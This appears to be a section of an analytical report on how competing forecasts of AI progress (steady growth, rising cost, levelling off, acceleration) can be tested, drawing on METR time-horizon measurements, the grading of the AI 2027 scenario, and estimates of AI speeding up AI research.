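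Großmann and colleagues saw something similar. When they trained on 20,000 materials, bigger models soon stopped helping, and the best fit included a floor on the loss. When they varied model size and the amount of data together, the fit no longer needed a separate floor. Gains still slowed above about 10 million parameters at every dataset size, so a shortage of data was only part of the explanation.

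The same design could test the claim that reinforcement learning is nearing its limits. A developer would raise RL compute tenfold on one base model, without changing the recipe, and then repeat the experiment on a larger base model. If performance levels off at the same point in both, the method is probably the limit. If it levels off higher with the larger model, as in the small experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the smaller base model was limiting the first result.

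To test the rising-cost view, researchers can compare successive models at a fixed budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and people achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better deal only below that budget. METR used a public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and people spend about $2,500 for every 1% gain in speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, including the compute for their experiments.

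GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. Progress between generations therefore did not come only from larger budgets, which is some evidence against the rising-cost view. But $10,000 spent on people would have bought a gain of about 4%, so the AI models were still poor value at the top of the range. METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and the gains are small enough for noise to matter.

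A third kind of experiment trains models with old algorithms at larger scales to test whether the advantage of better methods grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that it did, but their runs with the old architecture stopped below 10^17 FLOP. Runs up to 10^20 FLOP would cover about three of the untested orders of magnitude. Developers have little commercial reason to train outdated models, but the largest of these runs would use less than a five-thousandth of the compute that trained Chinchilla.

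Figures published by AI companies could also help test the theories. In *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pre-trained models improved over time and has asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so these figures could test the scaling laws directly on frontier models if companies also published the compute used to train each model. Figures from different companies would be hard to compare, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model splits it into tokens.

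### The record up to December 2026

So far, forecasters have missed in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That expert forecast an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, only double the four hours that Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Even at the slow rate that METR measured in 2025, that doubling would take about seven months. However, the comparison covers only software tasks with clear answers, and METR's measurements are unreliable for tasks this long.

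Predictions of a plateau have done worse, since later models exceeded the ceiling of about 200 minutes that Ge and colleagues fitted.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August its estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it averaged them. If progress continued at 75% of the predicted pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027; at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

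The rise from 65% doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the group graded differently the second time. It dropped some expired predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, and changed how it scored AI's effect on software research. That effect had been the worst result in the first grading, at 17% of the predicted pace. The group now thinks most of that shortfall arose because its scenario overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The leading company's revenue, by contrast, had moved ahead of the scenario by spring 2026.

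A score for pace can also make a large miss look small. If progress has run at 75% of the predicted speed for 19 months, it is about five months behind. But the scenario's curve for task length is so steep that a few months make a large difference. According to Naam, the scenario predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people months, on a scale like METR's. He also cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best models, by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours. On that measure, the scenario's prediction was too high by a factor of about ten or more.

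Naam compares *AI 2027* with research tasks inside AI companies and finds that it overestimates real task lengths more than 100-fold. This is a fair reason not to read the scenario's horizons as a description of real work, but the figure combines error in the forecast with the gap between AI performance on tests and in practice.

Nobody has scored a steady-growth forecast on the measures used to grade *AI 2027*. Such a forecast might have done as well or better, so the grading does not show which theory is more accurate. In addition, much of what distinguishes *AI 2027* is its forecast for a later period, when AI takes over AI research.

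The best evidence for that feedback so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR estimated about 2x, with a range of 1.3x to 3x. Infobae adds that METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the speed-up and, with great uncertainty, attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. This favours the acceleration view, but the bottom of METR's range meets the top of Greenblatt's. METR also warns that the earlier years it used for comparison may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the faster pace.

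The weakest evidence points the same way. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

METR's November tests showed weaker results where judgment matters. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, was not surprised, according to Newsroom America. The results fit what he has long argued, but they would be stronger evidence for his view if he had said beforehand how many of the AI-designed evaluations METR's staff would find useful.

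These results are also far from independent. Most concern the same few models, and several rely on METR's tasks, so counting each as a separate success or failure would exaggerate the evidence.

### What the four views predict for 2027 and 2028

In the table, "S" marks a prediction that someone who holds the view, or uses its methods, has stated in roughly this form. "I" marks an inference from the view's assumptions, and people who hold the view might not accept that inference.

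| | Steady growth | Rising cost | Levelling off | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of time horizons | 3.4- to 17-fold a year, depending on the period fitted (S) | Slower from 2027, perhaps later on tests that ignore cost (S) | Slower and slower, then flat until a new method arrives (S) | Each doubling takes less time than the last (S) |
| Growth of the ECI | About 14 points a year (I) | Falls from 14 towards 6 points a year (I) | Falls below 6 points a year (I) | Rises well above 14 points a year (I) |
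| Cost per completed task | Falls for any given task, with no claim about the newest ones (I) | Rises for the longest tasks that models can do (S) | Falls for tasks within reach, while spending more doesn't unlock the rest (I) | Falls faster as AI improves software (I) |
| Gain from ten times the RL compute | Unclear, but new methods make up for any shortfall (I) | Another jump in reasoning, for 5 to 10 times the training cost (S) | Small unless the recipe changes (I) | Grows as AI improves training methods (I) |
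| Progress if compute growth halves | Horizon growth also halves (S) | Slows at least in proportion (I) | Changes little, because compute isn't the limit (I) | Slows by less than half if AI labour can replace compute (I) |

The stated predictions about time horizons come from METR's fitted trends, Ge and colleagues, Ord, and the AI Futures Project. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker make the only stated prediction about compute. *METR Time Horizons* and Ord both say that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute. Because 13 of the table's 20 cells are inferences, the four camps have made far fewer explicit predictions than their confidence suggests.

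The ECI could distinguish steady growth from rising costs within two years. Steady growth at 14 points a year would add 28 points to the index in that time, while rising costs would hold growth to 6 points a year and add 12. If each forecast has a standard deviation of 5 points, a result that exactly matches one would favour it by about 170 to 1. But if Ord's slowdown means 11 points a year, the gap shrinks to 6 points and the ratio to 2 to 1.

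Horizons are a weaker test of acceleration. A steady doubling time of 131 days gives 5.6 doublings in two years. If the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, there are 7.7 doublings in the same period. Given the uncertainties from the first example, including measurement error, even a result that exactly matched one prediction would favour it over the other by only about 4 to 1.

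The RL row best distinguishes the rising-costs view from the levelling-off view, because only under the rising-costs view would a developer with unlimited money keep getting similar gains. The last row can't be tested until compute growth slows.

### How a fair test goes wrong

Forecasters can unintentionally spoil these comparisons, most easily by refitting a curve after it misses. A curve updated with every new model always passes close to the data, so it never seems to fail. Forecasters can avoid this problem by scoring the old forecast unchanged and treating the refitted curve as a new theory with no record yet.

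People who expect progress to level off can explain continued progress by adding another S-curve. They can make their view testable by saying how often they expect new methods to arrive. Suppose one camp expects a major new method every 3.8 years on average, a second camp expects one every 1.6 years, and arrivals are random. The chance of none in two years is 59% for the first camp and 29% for the second, so two years without one would favour the first camp's view by about 2 to 1, provided that both had already agreed what counts as a major new method.

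People who expect steady growth can similarly choose which period to fit. Over two years, METR's 207-day doubling time gives 3.5 doublings and its 89-day doubling time gives 8.2, more than the accelerating example. A forecaster who picks the doubling time after seeing the results can claim to have predicted almost anything except a plateau. She should name one in advance, or give each a probability and accept a wider forecast.

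A saturated measure makes the theories hard to tell apart, however carefully the test is run. Suppose we test the theories that predict five and three doublings on a set of tasks that runs out after two. The first theory gives a 99.9% chance that a model reaches the top and the second gives 84%, so a model that gets there favours the first by only 1.2 to 1. The best models of 2026 were already close to saturating METR's January suite, and the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November will help only until models can do those too.
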